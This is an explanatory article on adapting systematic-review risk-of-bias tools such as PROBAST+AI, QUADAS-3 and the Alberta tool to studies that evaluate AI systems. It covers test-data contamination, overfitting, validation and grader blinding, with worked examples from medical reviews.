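# Judging risk of bias in AI evaluation papers: adapting the appraisal tools of systematic reviews

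## What a risk-of-bias judgement is

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design, conduct or analysis makes its reported result differ systematically from the truth. People who write systematic reviews judge it for every study they include. The practice developed in medicine, where separate tools cover trials of treatments, studies of diagnostic tests and models that predict illness. Reviewers now want the same kind of judgement for evaluation papers, which report how well an AI system performs on some task. Much of the work is deciding which parts of the medical tools still apply.

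### Why reviewers rate studies one by one

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, describes the usual safeguard, a protocol written before the review starts that sets out which studies will qualify and how the review will treat them. Cochrane is an international network that has produced reviews of health research since 1993. If the studies are similar enough, a review may also pool their results statistically in a meta-analysis, for example to get one figure from ten papers on how accurately a chatbot answers questions about drug doses.

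Pooling studies does not correct their flaws. Cochrane warned in an earlier edition of its handbook that a meta-analysis of invalid studies may produce a misleading result. It also pointed out that results can be consistent even when every study is flawed. If all ten chatbot papers took their questions from one public website, and the chatbot's developers had included that website in its training text, all ten scores would probably be too high and would agree with each other. A reviewer could discover the problem only by reading how each team had obtained its questions.

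Higgins (2011), presenting Cochrane's tool for randomised trials (studies that assign patients to treatments by chance), notes that it is usually impossible to know how far bias has affected a particular trial's results. This is why the tools are used to judge the *risk* of bias. Someone appraising an AI evaluation has the reported score and a description of the methods, but not the true score, and has to judge whether methods of that kind are likely to have pushed the reported score away from the true one. *PROBAST* (Wolff, Moons and colleagues, 2019), the tool for studies of clinical prediction models, suggests comparing the study with how a methodologically robust study of the same question would have been run.

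### What the rating applies to

For studies of predictive models, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines risk of bias as the potential for systematic error in the estimates of a model's performance in its target population. A system will tend to score too high if it has already seen the test questions, and will score too low if a faulty answer key marks its correct answers as wrong.

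The rating therefore applies to a reported number, not to the system itself. According to Moons and colleagues, an appraiser may trust the performance figures for a poorly built model if the evaluation was careful, and distrust those for a well-built model if it was careless. The looser 2019 definition, by Wolff and colleagues, also counted shortcomings in a study that led to a model inadequate for the research question. The 2025 update moved these shortcomings into a separate rating of "quality", on the ground that the process of building a model has no true performance from which an estimate could deviate.

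One paper can also contain results that deserve different ratings. Higgins describes a cancer trial that takes deaths from a registry but has recurrence judged by a doctor who knows which treatment each patient received. The result for deaths is at low risk of bias, while the result for recurrence is at high risk. An evaluation paper has much the same split if it scores multiple-choice answers by computer and lets the developers grade the essays.

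A study can be rated at high risk of bias even if the researchers were careful. Higgins observes that a trial may use the best possible methods and still be at risk of bias, because in many trials of non-drug treatments researchers cannot hide from patients which treatment they got.

### Four things that are easily mistaken for it

Imprecision is random error from testing on too few cases. Suppose a system would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. One team tests it on 50 fresh questions and it gets 35 right, a score of 70% with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) from 56% to 81%. Another team uses 5,000 questions, but 1,500 of them were in the training data and the system gets all of those right. It scores 79%, with an interval from 78% to 80%. The second interval is much narrower but excludes the true value of 70%.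 Over many repeats, the first test would average 70%, but the second would still average 79%. Higgins likewise says that a small trial can have a low risk of bias but a wide interval, while a large one can be precise but badly biased.

Poor reporting leaves the appraiser unable to judge the risk of bias. If a paper says only that "experts graded the answers", the risk is unclear, because the experts may not have known which answers came from the system, or they may have built it. If another paper states that the developers graded their own system's answers and knew which ones they were, its reporting is better but its risk of bias is high. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, 2026), which covers studies in which people grade language models' answers to medical questions, at first had a separate domain for reporting. The tool's developers removed it after peer review, reasoning that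 poor reporting can lead to a rating of "unclear" but does not itself distort results.

Applicability is how well a study's data, system and outcome match the reviewer's question. Suppose a review asks how well chatbots answer the questions that patients type at home, and one included paper tests a chatbot on unpublished questions from a medical licensing exam, with a sound answer key and graders who do not know whose answers they are reading. Nothing in this design distorts the exam score, so the risk of bias is low, but the concern about applicability is high because the score is weak evidence of how well the chatbot answers patients' questions. The same paper would raise no such concern in a review of exam performance. Wolff and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in medicine, where researchers tested a model on hospital patients but the review is about primary care, where patients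 typically have milder disease. Such mismatches are common because reviewers usually set inclusion criteria broader than their question.

The last confusion is over the word "biased", which in most public discussion of AI describes a system that treats groups of people unfairly. Moons and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, meaning that a model's predictions benefit or disadvantage certain groups without a justified reason. Suppose a program that recognises skin cancer is right for 90% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, who make up a fifth of the clinic's patients. A study that tests it on a representative sample and reports an overall accuracy of 86%, along with both group figures, has a low risk of bias because it reports the program's accuracy correctly, even though the program is unfair. If the researchers had tested only light-skinned patients and presented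 90% as the accuracy for the whole clinic, the result would have been biased in the reviewer's sense too. The two problems can have a common cause, unrepresentative data, and the 2025 tool covers fairness throughout, but they are separate findings about a paper.

### Domains, signalling questions and ratings

Older appraisal tools often scored each study by adding up points for good features, so a study could offset a fatal flaw with a few minor strengths. Higgins advises against such scales for clinical trials because they mix the quality of reporting with the conduct of the trial and weight items in ways that are hard to justify.

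Current tools divide a study into domains instead. A domain is one area in which bias can arise, such as the choice of test cases or the analysis, and the appraiser rates each domain as a unit. Each domain has signalling questions about facts, such as whether the people who determined the outcome knew what information the model had. The usual answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, explain that a plain "yes" or "no" typically implies firm evidence, while the "probably" versions imply a judgement. "No information" is for cases where even a guess would be unreasonable. If an experienced trials unit runs a large trial for a regulator and the report omits a detail of the randomisation, "probably yes" may still be a fair answer.

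The appraiser then rates the domain low, high or unclear. Every PROBAST question is worded so that "yes" points to low risk, which makes a completed form easy to scan. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, a review of machine-learning models in medicine, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) rated a domain low if all its answers were "yes" or "probably yes", and unclear if the paper reported too little to answer the questions. If even one answer was "no" or "probably no", they had to judge whether the flaw was serious enough to rate the domain high. Higgins and colleagues set the threshold at *material* bias, so appraisers raise concerns only about issues likely to affect the conclusions one can draw from the study.

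The middle rating differs slightly between tools. In the current Cochrane tool for trials it is "some concerns", which means a milder worry about bias. In PROBAST it is "unclear", which means the paper does not give enough information to judge. The 2011 version of the Cochrane tool used "unclear" for missing information too, but also for cases where reviewers knew what had happened in a trial and did not know whether it mattered.

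Because the ratings depend so much on judgement, appraisers are asked to write down the facts behind each one, with quotations where possible. Cochrane also requires at least two people to rate every study independently, and to agree beforehand on how they will resolve disagreements. This takes time. When Cochrane surveyed 187 review authors about the first version of its trial tool, 88% had needed more than ten minutes to complete it and 7% more than an hour.

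### PROBAST and the step to AI

PROBAST stands for Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool. A prediction model here combines two or more facts about a patient, called predictors, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now or will suffer some event later. QRISK2, for example, estimates a person's cardiovascular risk. Wolff and colleagues developed PROBAST over seven rounds of a Delphi process, in which a panel of about forty experts commented on successive drafts. PROBAST has 20 signalling questions in four domains.

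| Domain | Questions | What it covers | One thing it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | Sources of data and choice of patients | Did the researchers include and exclude the right people? |
| Predictors | 3 | Definition and measurement of the model's inputs | Would each input be available when a doctor uses the model? |
| Outcome | 6 | Definition and measurement of what the model predicts | Did the assessors determine the outcome without knowing the predictors? |
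| Analysis | 9 | Statistical methods | Did the researchers handle missing data properly? |

Appraisers also rate the first three domains for applicability, which has no signalling questions. Three of the nine analysis questions apply only to studies that build a model. Appraisers complete the form for each distinct model, so a paper that compares five models may need five assessments.

PROBAST became the starting point for AI papers mainly because nothing in its four domains depends on how a model arrives at its prediction. Andaur Navarro and colleagues point out that traditional clinical models already resemble supervised machine learning, because both involve fitting a model to cases with known outcomes and trying to predict the outcome in new cases. They applied PROBAST to 152 studies of machine-learning models and had to drop only one question, which applied only to regression models.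 They rated 171 analyses, 152 of newly developed models and 19 external validations (a term explained below), and found 148 (87%) at high risk of bias, mostly because of the analysis domain. For 79 of the 152 developed models, the paper also did not make clear whether the people determining the outcome had known the predictors.

A system that answers questions resembles a prediction model, with its answer as the prediction, the answer key as the recorded outcome, and the test question in place of the patient. Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance holds. Moons and colleagues, who produced the 2025 update PROBAST+AI, expected the original questions to fit AI-based prediction models largely unchanged, but they had clinical prediction in mind. Ye holds that even the updated tool does not apply to studies of language models answering medical questions. A predicted probability can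 be compared directly with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read a paragraph of free-text advice and decide whether it is right, and PROBAST has no domain for that judgement.

### Training data, test data and validation

Developers build a model from training data, which clinical papers also call development data. They or others then estimate its performance on test data. The training and test data should not overlap. Moons and colleagues add that the test data should ideally not be used to choose between models or to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns.

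The reason is overfitting. A model picks up accidents of its training data along with the real patterns, so it does better on those cases than it will on new ones. How much this inflates the reported score depends on the kind of test. Suppose a team uses 10,000 images from one hospital to build a program that reads chest X-rays.

- Apparent performance is the program's score on the same 10,000 images. It contains the full effect of any overfitting.
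- Internal validation uses data split off or resampled from the data that built the program. The team might train on 8,000 images and test on the other 2,000, or repeat the exercise with different portions held back (cross-validation).
- External validation uses data from a source that played no part in building the program, such as a hospital in another country. Wolff and colleagues also count data that the same investigators collected in a later period.

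Authors often describe a random split of their data as external validation. Wolff and colleagues call this a mistake, since the two parts differ only by chance. They consider the split an inefficient form of internal validation because it leaves fewer cases to learn from. In the X-ray example, all 2,000 test images would come from the same machines and the same mix of patients as the training images, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that the model works at another hospital. External validation is uncommon. Only 19 of the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed included an external validation of the model they had developed.

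Overfitting also explains why PROBAST's analysis domain includes a question about sample size, even though imprecision is supposed to be separate from bias. A model trained on too few cases overfits more, which inflates its apparent score. But when a paper only tests an existing system, a small test set mainly widens the interval around the score, and an appraiser should hesitate to call that bias.

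In medical papers, "validation data" typically means data that researchers use only to evaluate a finished model, often from an external source, whereas in computer science it typically means data that developers hold back during construction and use for tuning, before the final test on other data. A "validation accuracy" of 94% in a machine-learning paper may therefore be the score that developers used to pick the best of fifty versions, and part of the chosen version's lead is usually due to luck. Moons and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by applying the term to any data used to evaluate a model's performance. Few papers define the term, so an appraiser has to work out from the methods section whether anyone made a choice about the system after seeing its score on those data.

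## Choosing a tool for the kind of study

The right tool depends mostly on what the system produces and on whether the researchers built it, tested it or did both. If the system estimates the probability of a disease or a later event, reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, which has separate parts for building a model and for testing one. If the system serves as a diagnostic test and the paper compares its results with a definitive diagnosis, they can use QUADAS-3. Neither tool was designed for systems that answer questions in free text, and the Alberta tool described by Ye is meant to fill that gap.

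Some papers fit both tools. A program that reads chest X-rays may output a probability of tuberculosis, which its developers turn into a yes or no by picking a cut-off. PROBAST+AI fits better if reviewers want to know whether the probabilities are right or how well teams have built such models, while QUADAS-3 fits better if they want to know how many cases the program would catch and how many healthy people it would wrongly flag. Moons and colleagues refer readers to a published decision tree for choosing among the tools for diagnostic and prognostic research.

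A reviewer who searches for an AI checklist will mostly find reporting guidelines. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) mapped 46 frameworks, of which most were reporting guidelines and few were validated tools. A reporting guideline such as TRIPOD+AI lists what authors should report about a prediction model, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a biased test. An earlier survey, *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, found only two tools devoted to risk of bias, the AI versions of PROBAST and QUADAS, and both were unfinished at the time. It also found 23 tools that lacked an adequate account of their development.

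### How experts agreed on PROBAST+AI

According to Moons and colleagues, the 2019 version of PROBAST did not cover the methods that machine learning developers use, often wrongly, when one outcome is much rarer than the other. It also did not account for how neural networks and tree-based models (which sort cases through a series of splits) handle predictors. In October 2020 the team surveyed more than 50 researchers who had worked on a review of covid-19 prediction models and had each applied PROBAST several times. The survey led to a list of 26 candidate questions, which went through three Delphi rounds and a meeting.

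| Stage | Date | People who took part | Signalling questions on the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi round 1 | July to September 2021 | 95 of 201 invited | 26 |
| Delphi round 2 | January to March 2023 | 144 of 294 invited | 21 on development, 22 on evaluation |
| Delphi round 3 | May to July 2023 | 131 of 299 invited | 18 on development, 19 on evaluation |
| Consensus meeting | October 2023 | 26 of 29 invited | 16 on development, 18 on evaluation |

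A question needed the support of at least 80% of respondents. If it fell short but still seemed essential, the team reworded it and tested it again in the next round. Most questions had strong support by the time of the meeting, so participants discussed and voted on only ten, all new or reworded since the third round.

Fewer than half of the people invited to each Delphi round responded. The process also measured only whether experts agreed on what to ask, so it cannot show whether two appraisers using the finished form would give a paper the same ratings.

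### Quality of the model and risk of bias in its score

Moons and colleagues compare building a model to manufacturing a drug or a medical device. Manufacturing happens once, but researchers can test the product many times. Their tool therefore has separate parts for development and evaluation. The development part has 16 signalling questions, which lead to a rating of quality. The evaluation part has 18, which lead to a rating of risk of bias.

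The development and evaluation parts share eleven questions on participants, predictors and outcome, including whether the researchers' exclusions left a representative dataset and whether each predictor would be available when a doctor used the model. Only the analysis questions differ. The five for development include one on steps against overfitting, and the seven for evaluation include questions on data leakage and resampling. Both lists also have a question on sample size, even though a small test set mainly causes imprecision rather than bias.

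A model's development can be rated low in quality even when a test of the model has a low risk of bias. Suppose a hospital builds a model to predict sepsis from the records of 300 patients, only 25 of whom developed it, and does nothing about overfitting. The quality of development is low. Another team then applies the unchanged model to 6,000 consecutive patients at three other hospitals, and its doctors diagnose sepsis by a fixed definition without seeing the predictions. Given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who develops it only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The model is poor, but the 61% figure is trustworthy because nothing in the test biased it.

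Suppose a careful team builds a sepsis model from 200,000 records, and a hospital tests it. The doctors there who decide which patients had sepsis can see the model's alerts. In doubtful cases they will tend to record sepsis where the model predicted it, so the model's score will be too high, however good the model is.

### The four steps

PROBAST+AI keeps the four steps of the 2019 tool.

1. The appraiser specifies the purpose of the assessment under the headings population, index model (the one under appraisal), comparator model, outcome, timing and setting, and adds the model's intended use. A sepsis review might cover adults on general wards, compare machine-learning models with the wards' existing warning score, and ask about sepsis within 48 hours. The appraiser will later judge applicability against this description.
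2. The appraiser classifies the study as development, evaluation or both, and notes whether the evaluation is apparent, internal or external.
3. For each domain, the appraiser records the relevant facts, answers the signalling questions, chooses a rating and writes down the reasons. The first three domains also get a rating for applicability.
4. The appraiser combines the domain ratings into overall judgements, with quality kept apart from risk of bias.

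The second step determines which parts of the form the appraiser fills in. A paper that only tests an existing model on new patients needs the evaluation part. If the researchers also added a predictor to the model, it needs the development part too. A paper that only builds a model usually needs both parts, because such papers nearly always report how well the model did on its training data.

One paper may need several assessments. Suppose a team builds a model at one hospital, cross-validates it there and tests it at a second hospital. The appraiser completes the development part once and the evaluation part twice. For the cross-validation, the appraiser can copy the answers on participants, predictors and outcome from the development part, since the patients are the same. Those answers may differ for the second hospital. Assessments of other models in the same paper will often share many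 answers too.

### What changed from 2019

| | PROBAST (2019) | PROBAST+AI (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling questions | 20, three of them only for studies that build a model | 34: 16 for development and 18 for evaluation, with 11 in common |
| What appraisers rate | Risk of bias, for development and evaluation alike | Quality of development, and risk of bias in evaluation |
| Participants domain | 2 questions | 3 questions; now "participants and data sources" |
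| Predictors domain | 3 questions | 4 questions |
| Outcome domain | 6 questions | 4 questions |
| Analysis domain | 9 questions | 5 for development, 7 for evaluation |
| Applicability | 3 ratings | 3 ratings for each part |
| Correction for rare outcomes | Not covered | One question in each part |
| Fairness | Less explicit | Part of the guidance for all four domains |

The questions on rare outcomes concern class imbalance. If only 2% of patients have a disease, developers often duplicate the sick patients or discard healthy ones until the training data are half sick and half healthy. A model trained this way will overestimate risk unless it is recalibrated, so the development question is whether the developers did this. The evaluation question is whether the test data kept their natural proportions. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of sick people and correctly clears 90% of healthy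 ones. In a test set that is half sick, 90% of the people it flags have the disease. In the real population, where 2% are sick, only about 16% of the people it flags have it.

None of the 34 questions mentions fairness by name, so an appraiser who uses only the summary form could miss it. The detail on fairness is in a supplementary document that briefly explains each question. Most worked examples are still in the long explanation published with the 2019 tool, which Moons and colleagues keep as the main background text.

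### QUADAS-3 for diagnostic accuracy

A diagnostic accuracy study gives a group of people the test being evaluated, called the index test, and compares the results with the best available diagnosis. The index test can be an AI program. Reviewers have mostly appraised such studies with QUADAS-2, which dates from 2011. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published its successor, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool on its website, recommends it for reviews of tests used in diagnosis, screening or staging.

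QUADAS-3 has six phases, and the University of Bristol sets out how often reviewers carry out each one. The examples in the table are for an imaginary review of AI programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays.

| Phase | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the questions the review will answer | Once per review | How accurate are the programs in adults who come to a clinic with a cough? |
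| 2. Define the ideal test accuracy trial for each question | Once per review | See below |
| 3. Draw a flow diagram | Once per study | 900 adults enrolled, 840 X-rayed, 610 with a laboratory result |
| 4. Identify the accuracy estimates to assess | Once per study | Share of cases detected at the manufacturer's cut-off |
| 5. Assess risk of bias and applicability | For each estimate | Analysis domain at high risk, because the estimate leaves out the 230 adults who had an X-ray but no laboratory result |
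| 6. Make an overall judgement | For each estimate | High risk of bias |

The ideal trial is a written description of the study that would best answer the review's question. For the tuberculosis question, it might enrol every adult with a cough at a range of clinics, run a fixed version of the program at a cut-off chosen in advance, test everyone's sputum in a laboratory and include everyone in the analysis. It helps reviewers judge applicability and focus their assessment of bias. If a study took half its X-rays from a tuberculosis hospital and half from healthy job applicants, it clearly departs from the ideal and probably overstates the program's accuracy, because advanced disease is easy to tell from healthy lungs. Wolff and colleagues had already suggested a comparison with a robust study for PROBAST. Writing the comparison down once per review ensures that all the appraisers use the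 same one.

This idea does not depend on medicine. A review of how well chatbots answer tax questions could start from an ideal test with fresh questions from taxpayers and an answer key written by several tax advisers. However, the pilots of QUADAS-3 so far concerned diagnostic accuracy. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them: the steering group applied a draft to five papers, 16 people tried it at a conference workshop, seven researchers thought aloud while using it, and seven review authors used it in five reviews. The users generally liked the ideal trial and the assessment of single estimates, but wanted more guidance, including worked examples.

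Rating each estimate separately matters for AI papers because they often report several. A paper might give a program's accuracy at the hospital that supplied its training data and again at a hospital abroad. QUADAS-2 produced one set of ratings for the whole study, whereas QUADAS-3 allows different ratings for the two figures. In *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, a framework that assigns each study to a tool according to its task, reviewers may pick one estimate per question for a summary if they fix the rule for choosing it beforehand. Otherwise, they could easily pick the most flattering number. They consider relevance to the review's question first, then which endpoint and test set the study had named in advance.

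The same framework covers papers that compare an AI program with doctors, or doctors with and without the program's help. For these papers, appraisers also need QUADAS-C, an extension published in 2021 for use with QUADAS-2. Current guidance recommends using an adapted form of it with QUADAS-3. Appraisers assess the accuracy of each test and then answer further questions about the comparison, such as whether the doctors read the images without knowing the program's result. QUADAS-C does not cover applicability.

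Two of the four domains in QUADAS-3, participants and index test, have close counterparts in QUADAS-2. The third, target condition, concerns the disease the test is meant to detect. The fourth, analysis, replaces "flow and timing", which covered how patients moved through the study and the interval between the test and the definitive diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Imaging for Predicting Preoperative Extraprostatic Extension in Prostate Cancer* had already made a similar change, replacing some QUADAS-2 criteria with ones from PROBAST to create its own analysis domain.

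### The unsettled status of QUADAS-AI

QUADAS-3 is a general tool for tests of any kind, and a separate team has been working on a version for AI. An AI version is needed because QUADAS-2 might not fully capture problems such as overfitting and data leakage, as *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* warned after using it.

Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) published a protocol for QUADAS-AI, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, and aimed to finish the tool by the end of 2024. By July 2024 they had searched the literature and studied existing reviews of diagnostic AI, just over half of which had used QUADAS-2. They still had to survey experts, hold a focus group with patients and the public, run a Delphi process with perhaps 150 people and pilot the tool. Searches of PubMed and the web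 had found no final version as of early December 2026. López Medina and colleagues, whose search ran to the end of February 2026, list only the protocol and describe the tool as in development.

Reviewers have treated the unfinished tool inconsistently. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* (Zhang, Hui and colleagues, 2025) considered it, noted that it was still a draft with immature signalling questions, and used QUADAS-2 instead. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (Ciccone, Garofano and colleagues, 2025) applied it as a finished tool with the four domains of QUADAS-2, and rated only 21% of its 23 studies at low risk for flow and timing. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* also used four domains and called it a "consensus-based tool".

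de Moraes, Matheus and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, describe five domains, the extra one being the quality and representativeness of the input data. They rated every study at low risk in every domain, including the one for the reference standard. Yet their table of study characteristics gives no method of diagnosis for two of the four studies it lists, so a reader cannot see from it what the low rating rests on.

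Ratings labelled "QUADAS-AI" in different reviews are therefore not comparable, and the final tool may match none of them. Guni and colleagues planned to build on QUADAS-3 if a draft became available in time. In that case, "analysis" would probably replace "flow and timing", which all three of these reviews used. For now, a safer choice for reviewers of diagnostic AI is QUADAS-3 plus a few extra questions about AI, all listed in the review's protocol. Readers of a review that cites QUADAS-AI should check which questions the reviewers answered.

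### Where these tools stop

*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies and found no single appraisal tool that fitted them all. Deep brain stimulation treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted in the brain. Researchers have used AI to choose patients, locate the target during surgery, program the device and adjust the current from moment to moment.

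According to the review, PROBAST assumes a defined set of predictors, a defined clinical outcome and an analysis in which each patient is one case. Programs that locate the target may instead classify single points in a brain scan or along an electrode's path, so that one patient supplies many cases. Other studies have no patients, so an appraiser cannot judge whether the exclusions left a representative group of participants. In one of these, a program learned to control stimulation of two brain areas in simulated models of Parkinson's disease and was scored by how much it reduced simulated tremor. The review discusses the original PROBAST, but PROBAST+AI keeps the questions about participants, predictors and outcomes, so the same difficulty would arise with it.

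Souei and colleagues had two reviewers independently appraise every study on four points:

- whether the sample was large enough for the complexity of the model, and whether one class of cases was much rarer than another;
- whether the researchers had kept each patient's data entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set;
- whether there was an external validation, and how independent it was;
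- whether the code, the trained model or the data were available.

The reviewers did not add these items up into a score, since no one has validated a way of weighting them across such different designs. The short list still let them compare studies across the whole field. About 6% of the studies included external validation, and in 26% the model had more input features than training cases, which makes overfitting likely.

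The list has weaknesses as a measure of bias. Publishing code helps others find errors but does not change the reported score. The list also omits the answer key, although the review notes that specialists disagree when they interpret the electrical recordings used to find the target. A program trained and tested on labels from the same surgeon could pass on all four points and still have a misleading score.

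The reviewers could instead have chosen a tool for each study based on its task, as in the dental framework. PROBAST+AI seems suited to the 36 studies on choosing patients and predicting outcomes, and only the rest would have needed something new. This would have given a more thorough appraisal of those 36, but readers could not have compared ratings across the review.

Most AI evaluations outside medicine don't meet any of PROBAST's three assumptions. In a test of whether a system can repair faulty software, the cases are pieces of code, the system chooses which files to read, and success means that the repaired program passes a set of checks. An appraiser could still ask where the cases came from, whether the checks were sound and how the researchers calculated the score, but would have to write the signalling questions first.

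## Rewriting the domains for question-answering systems

Two medical research teams have already written appraisal forms for question-answering systems. One adapted PROBAST for its own review, and the other built the Alberta tool for studies in which people grade a language model's answers.

### Questions in place of patients

Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, reviewed text-based systems for doctors and other health workers. Each included paper had to describe a complete system and test it, either on questions with known answers or with users. The team searched four databases in February 2023, found 7,506 records, read 167 papers in full and included 79.

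They knew of no directly relevant appraisal tool, so they adapted the 2019 version of PROBAST. They treated a question-answering system as a kind of prediction model, which gave them counterparts for three of PROBAST's domains:

- Participants became questions. The patients in a study should resemble those on whom doctors will use the model, and in the same way the test questions should resemble the ones that clinicians ask.
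- Predictors became input features, meaning the properties of a text that a system computes with, such as how often each word occurs. PROBAST has a question on whether researchers measured the predictors without knowing the outcome. Its counterpart is whether developers chose the features without looking at the correct answers.
- Outcomes became answers. This domain took in where the answers came from and how the researchers used them to evaluate the system.

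The raters judged each of these for risk of bias and for applicability to general clinical practice. Kell assessed every paper, two colleagues assessed half each, and another colleague settled any disagreements that remained after discussion.

The article names no counterpart to PROBAST's fourth domain, analysis. It mentions data splitting only in the caption to the chart of ratings, which gives a failure to separate training and evaluation data as one example of bias but doesn't specify the domain in which raters recorded it. Anyone reusing the adaptation should check the modified form, which the journal published as a supplement, and add an analysis domain if it has none. The domain matters for these papers because, according to Kell and colleagues, 31 studies measured accuracy by internal cross-validation and only 17 on an independent dataset, and PROBAST's analysis questions were written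 to address such differences.

Other reviewers of language-processing research have kept the analysis domain. Guellil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural language processing for detecting adverse drug events*, describe a review of 178 studies of programs that find drug side effects in text such as doctors' notes and social media posts. They kept all four domains and 16 of the 20 original questions. In the analysis domain, they looked at how researchers had represented the text, chosen an algorithm and tuned its hyperparameters. The form needed little rewriting because many of these programs only sort texts by whether they mention a side effect, which is close to what a diagnostic model does.

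### What the adapted form found

Kell and colleagues rated 85% of the systems at high overall risk of bias, mainly because of the questions. Many studies used unrealistically simple questions, or covered too few topics for a system meant to handle medicine in general. Most questions were hypothetical, and health professionals had not written them. Only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations.

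Kell and colleagues explain some of their ratings in an appendix. They rated two studies at high risk of bias even though these started from real questions from doctors, because the researchers had picked simple questions or simplified the compound ones. In seven papers, the researchers had written the questions themselves from a template. Kell and colleagues rated most of these at high risk too, but rated two at low risk because their systems had a narrower purpose, helping to produce rules for prescribing drugs.

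For input features, most systems were at low risk of bias. For answers, the risk was unclear in most papers because they did not properly describe the source of the answers or the method of evaluation. Concerns about applicability were high for most papers, again because of the answers. A system that returns a single word or the name of a disease gives a doctor little guidance on what to do.

The 85% is close to the 87% that Andaur Navarro and colleagues found, but their figure was mostly due to the analysis domain. Kell's team defined bias as a difference between the problem a paper set out to solve and what its researchers did, so unrealistic questions could raise a paper's risk rating even if the score on them was accurate. Reviewers who treat realism as a matter of applicability would probably have rated fewer of the 79 papers at high risk of bias.

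The papers were also far from independent of each other. In 46 of them, at least some of the questions came from an expert panel, often the one that writes questions for BioASQ, a recurring competition in biomedical question answering. One BioASQ question asks for the most common disease caused by faulty or missing primary cilia, hair-like structures on cells. If raters think such questions are too technical for a general clinical system, dozens of papers get a high rating for the same reason. Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) have since published *RealMedQA*, a pilot dataset of more realistic clinical questions.

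### The age of the systems

The 79 papers date from 2006 to 2022, and about half appeared before 2018, when Google released the language model BERT. A typical system searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and picked out a relevant phrase or passage. The review's text counts nine studies that used pretrained language models, although its table lists BERT or a similar model for more than 25. The nine studies used the models for tasks such as finding the answer within a passage and reordering sentences by relevance. The team ran its search only ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the ratings provide almost no evidence about studies of today's chatbots.

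The input-features domain fits current language models least well, because these models take in the text itself rather than features chosen by researchers. The people testing a model now choose the wording of the prompt, the documents they supply and the tools the system may use. An appraiser could keep the domain for these choices and borrow another PROBAST question, on whether each input would be available in ordinary use. For example, if researchers paste the relevant treatment guideline into every prompt, the score will be too high for a system that doctors will use without the guideline.

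### A tool for answers that people grade

Ye and a steering committee wrote the first draft of the Alberta tool (AQAT:RoB). The draft had seven domains and 12 potential sources of bias. They drew on three recent reviews of such studies and on older tools for trials, diagnostic tests and observational studies. They do not name PROBAST among the tools they drew on.

In May 2025, a panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient partners, rated each source of bias from 1 (not a potential source) to 5 (high potential). An item would be removed only if more than half of the panel gave it a 1 or a 2. No item met that condition, but the committee reworded five in response to comments. Sixteen participants then met online and discussed each item until they agreed unanimously. Four physicians tried the form on 16 studies, and their ratings agreed well enough that the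 team held no further rounds of development before submitting its article.

This exercise was much smaller than the one behind PROBAST+AI. Most of the Alberta experts also came from one Canadian province, which Ye acknowledges as a limitation.

The final tool has five domains and nine subdomains. The examples below follow Ye's guidance.

| Domain | Subdomain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
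| Questions | Source | Researchers write the questions for a chatbot that is meant for patients |
| Questions | Selection | They keep only the short questions from a larger collection |
| Questions | Manipulation | They correct the spelling or split a long question into parts |
| Reference answers | Source | They write model answers to a higher standard than doctors' real replies |
| Reference answers | Selection | When several answers are valid, they always pick the most detailed one |
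| Language model's answers | Selection | They generate five answers to each question and grade only the best |
| Evaluators | Selection | Patients grade medical accuracy, or doctors judge how empathetic patients would find an answer |
| Evaluators | Blinding | The graders know which answers came from the chatbot |
| Outcomes | Performance metrics | The chatbot is meant to write concise summaries, but the graders score its tone |

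AQAT:RoB uses prompts called "supports for judgment" instead of signalling questions. These describe what to look for in the paper, such as how the researchers selected their graders. The appraiser then rates the subdomain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. This leaves more to the appraiser's discretion, because the tool doesn't link particular answers to particular ratings.

### Why reporting and conflicts of interest lost their ratings

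The first version of the tool had rated domains for reporting and conflicts of interest. In February 2026, after comments from peer reviewers, the whole panel voted to turn both into "additional considerations", which appraisers read but do not rate. The panel stopped rating reporting because a vague description does not itself distort a result. Ye similarly argues that a conflict of interest may lead to bias but is not a separate mechanism of bias. For example, if a company's employees grade its chatbot too generously, the appraiser can record the error in grading under evaluators, and rating the conflict separately would count the same fault twice.

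The argument is weaker when a conflict affects something the paper doesn't report. A company might run six tests and publish the best three, and an appraiser who saw only the paper could not point to a flaw in those three. Under Ye's guidance, authors should still disclose conflicts and reduce them where possible, so a reviewer can at least record each study's funding next to its ratings.

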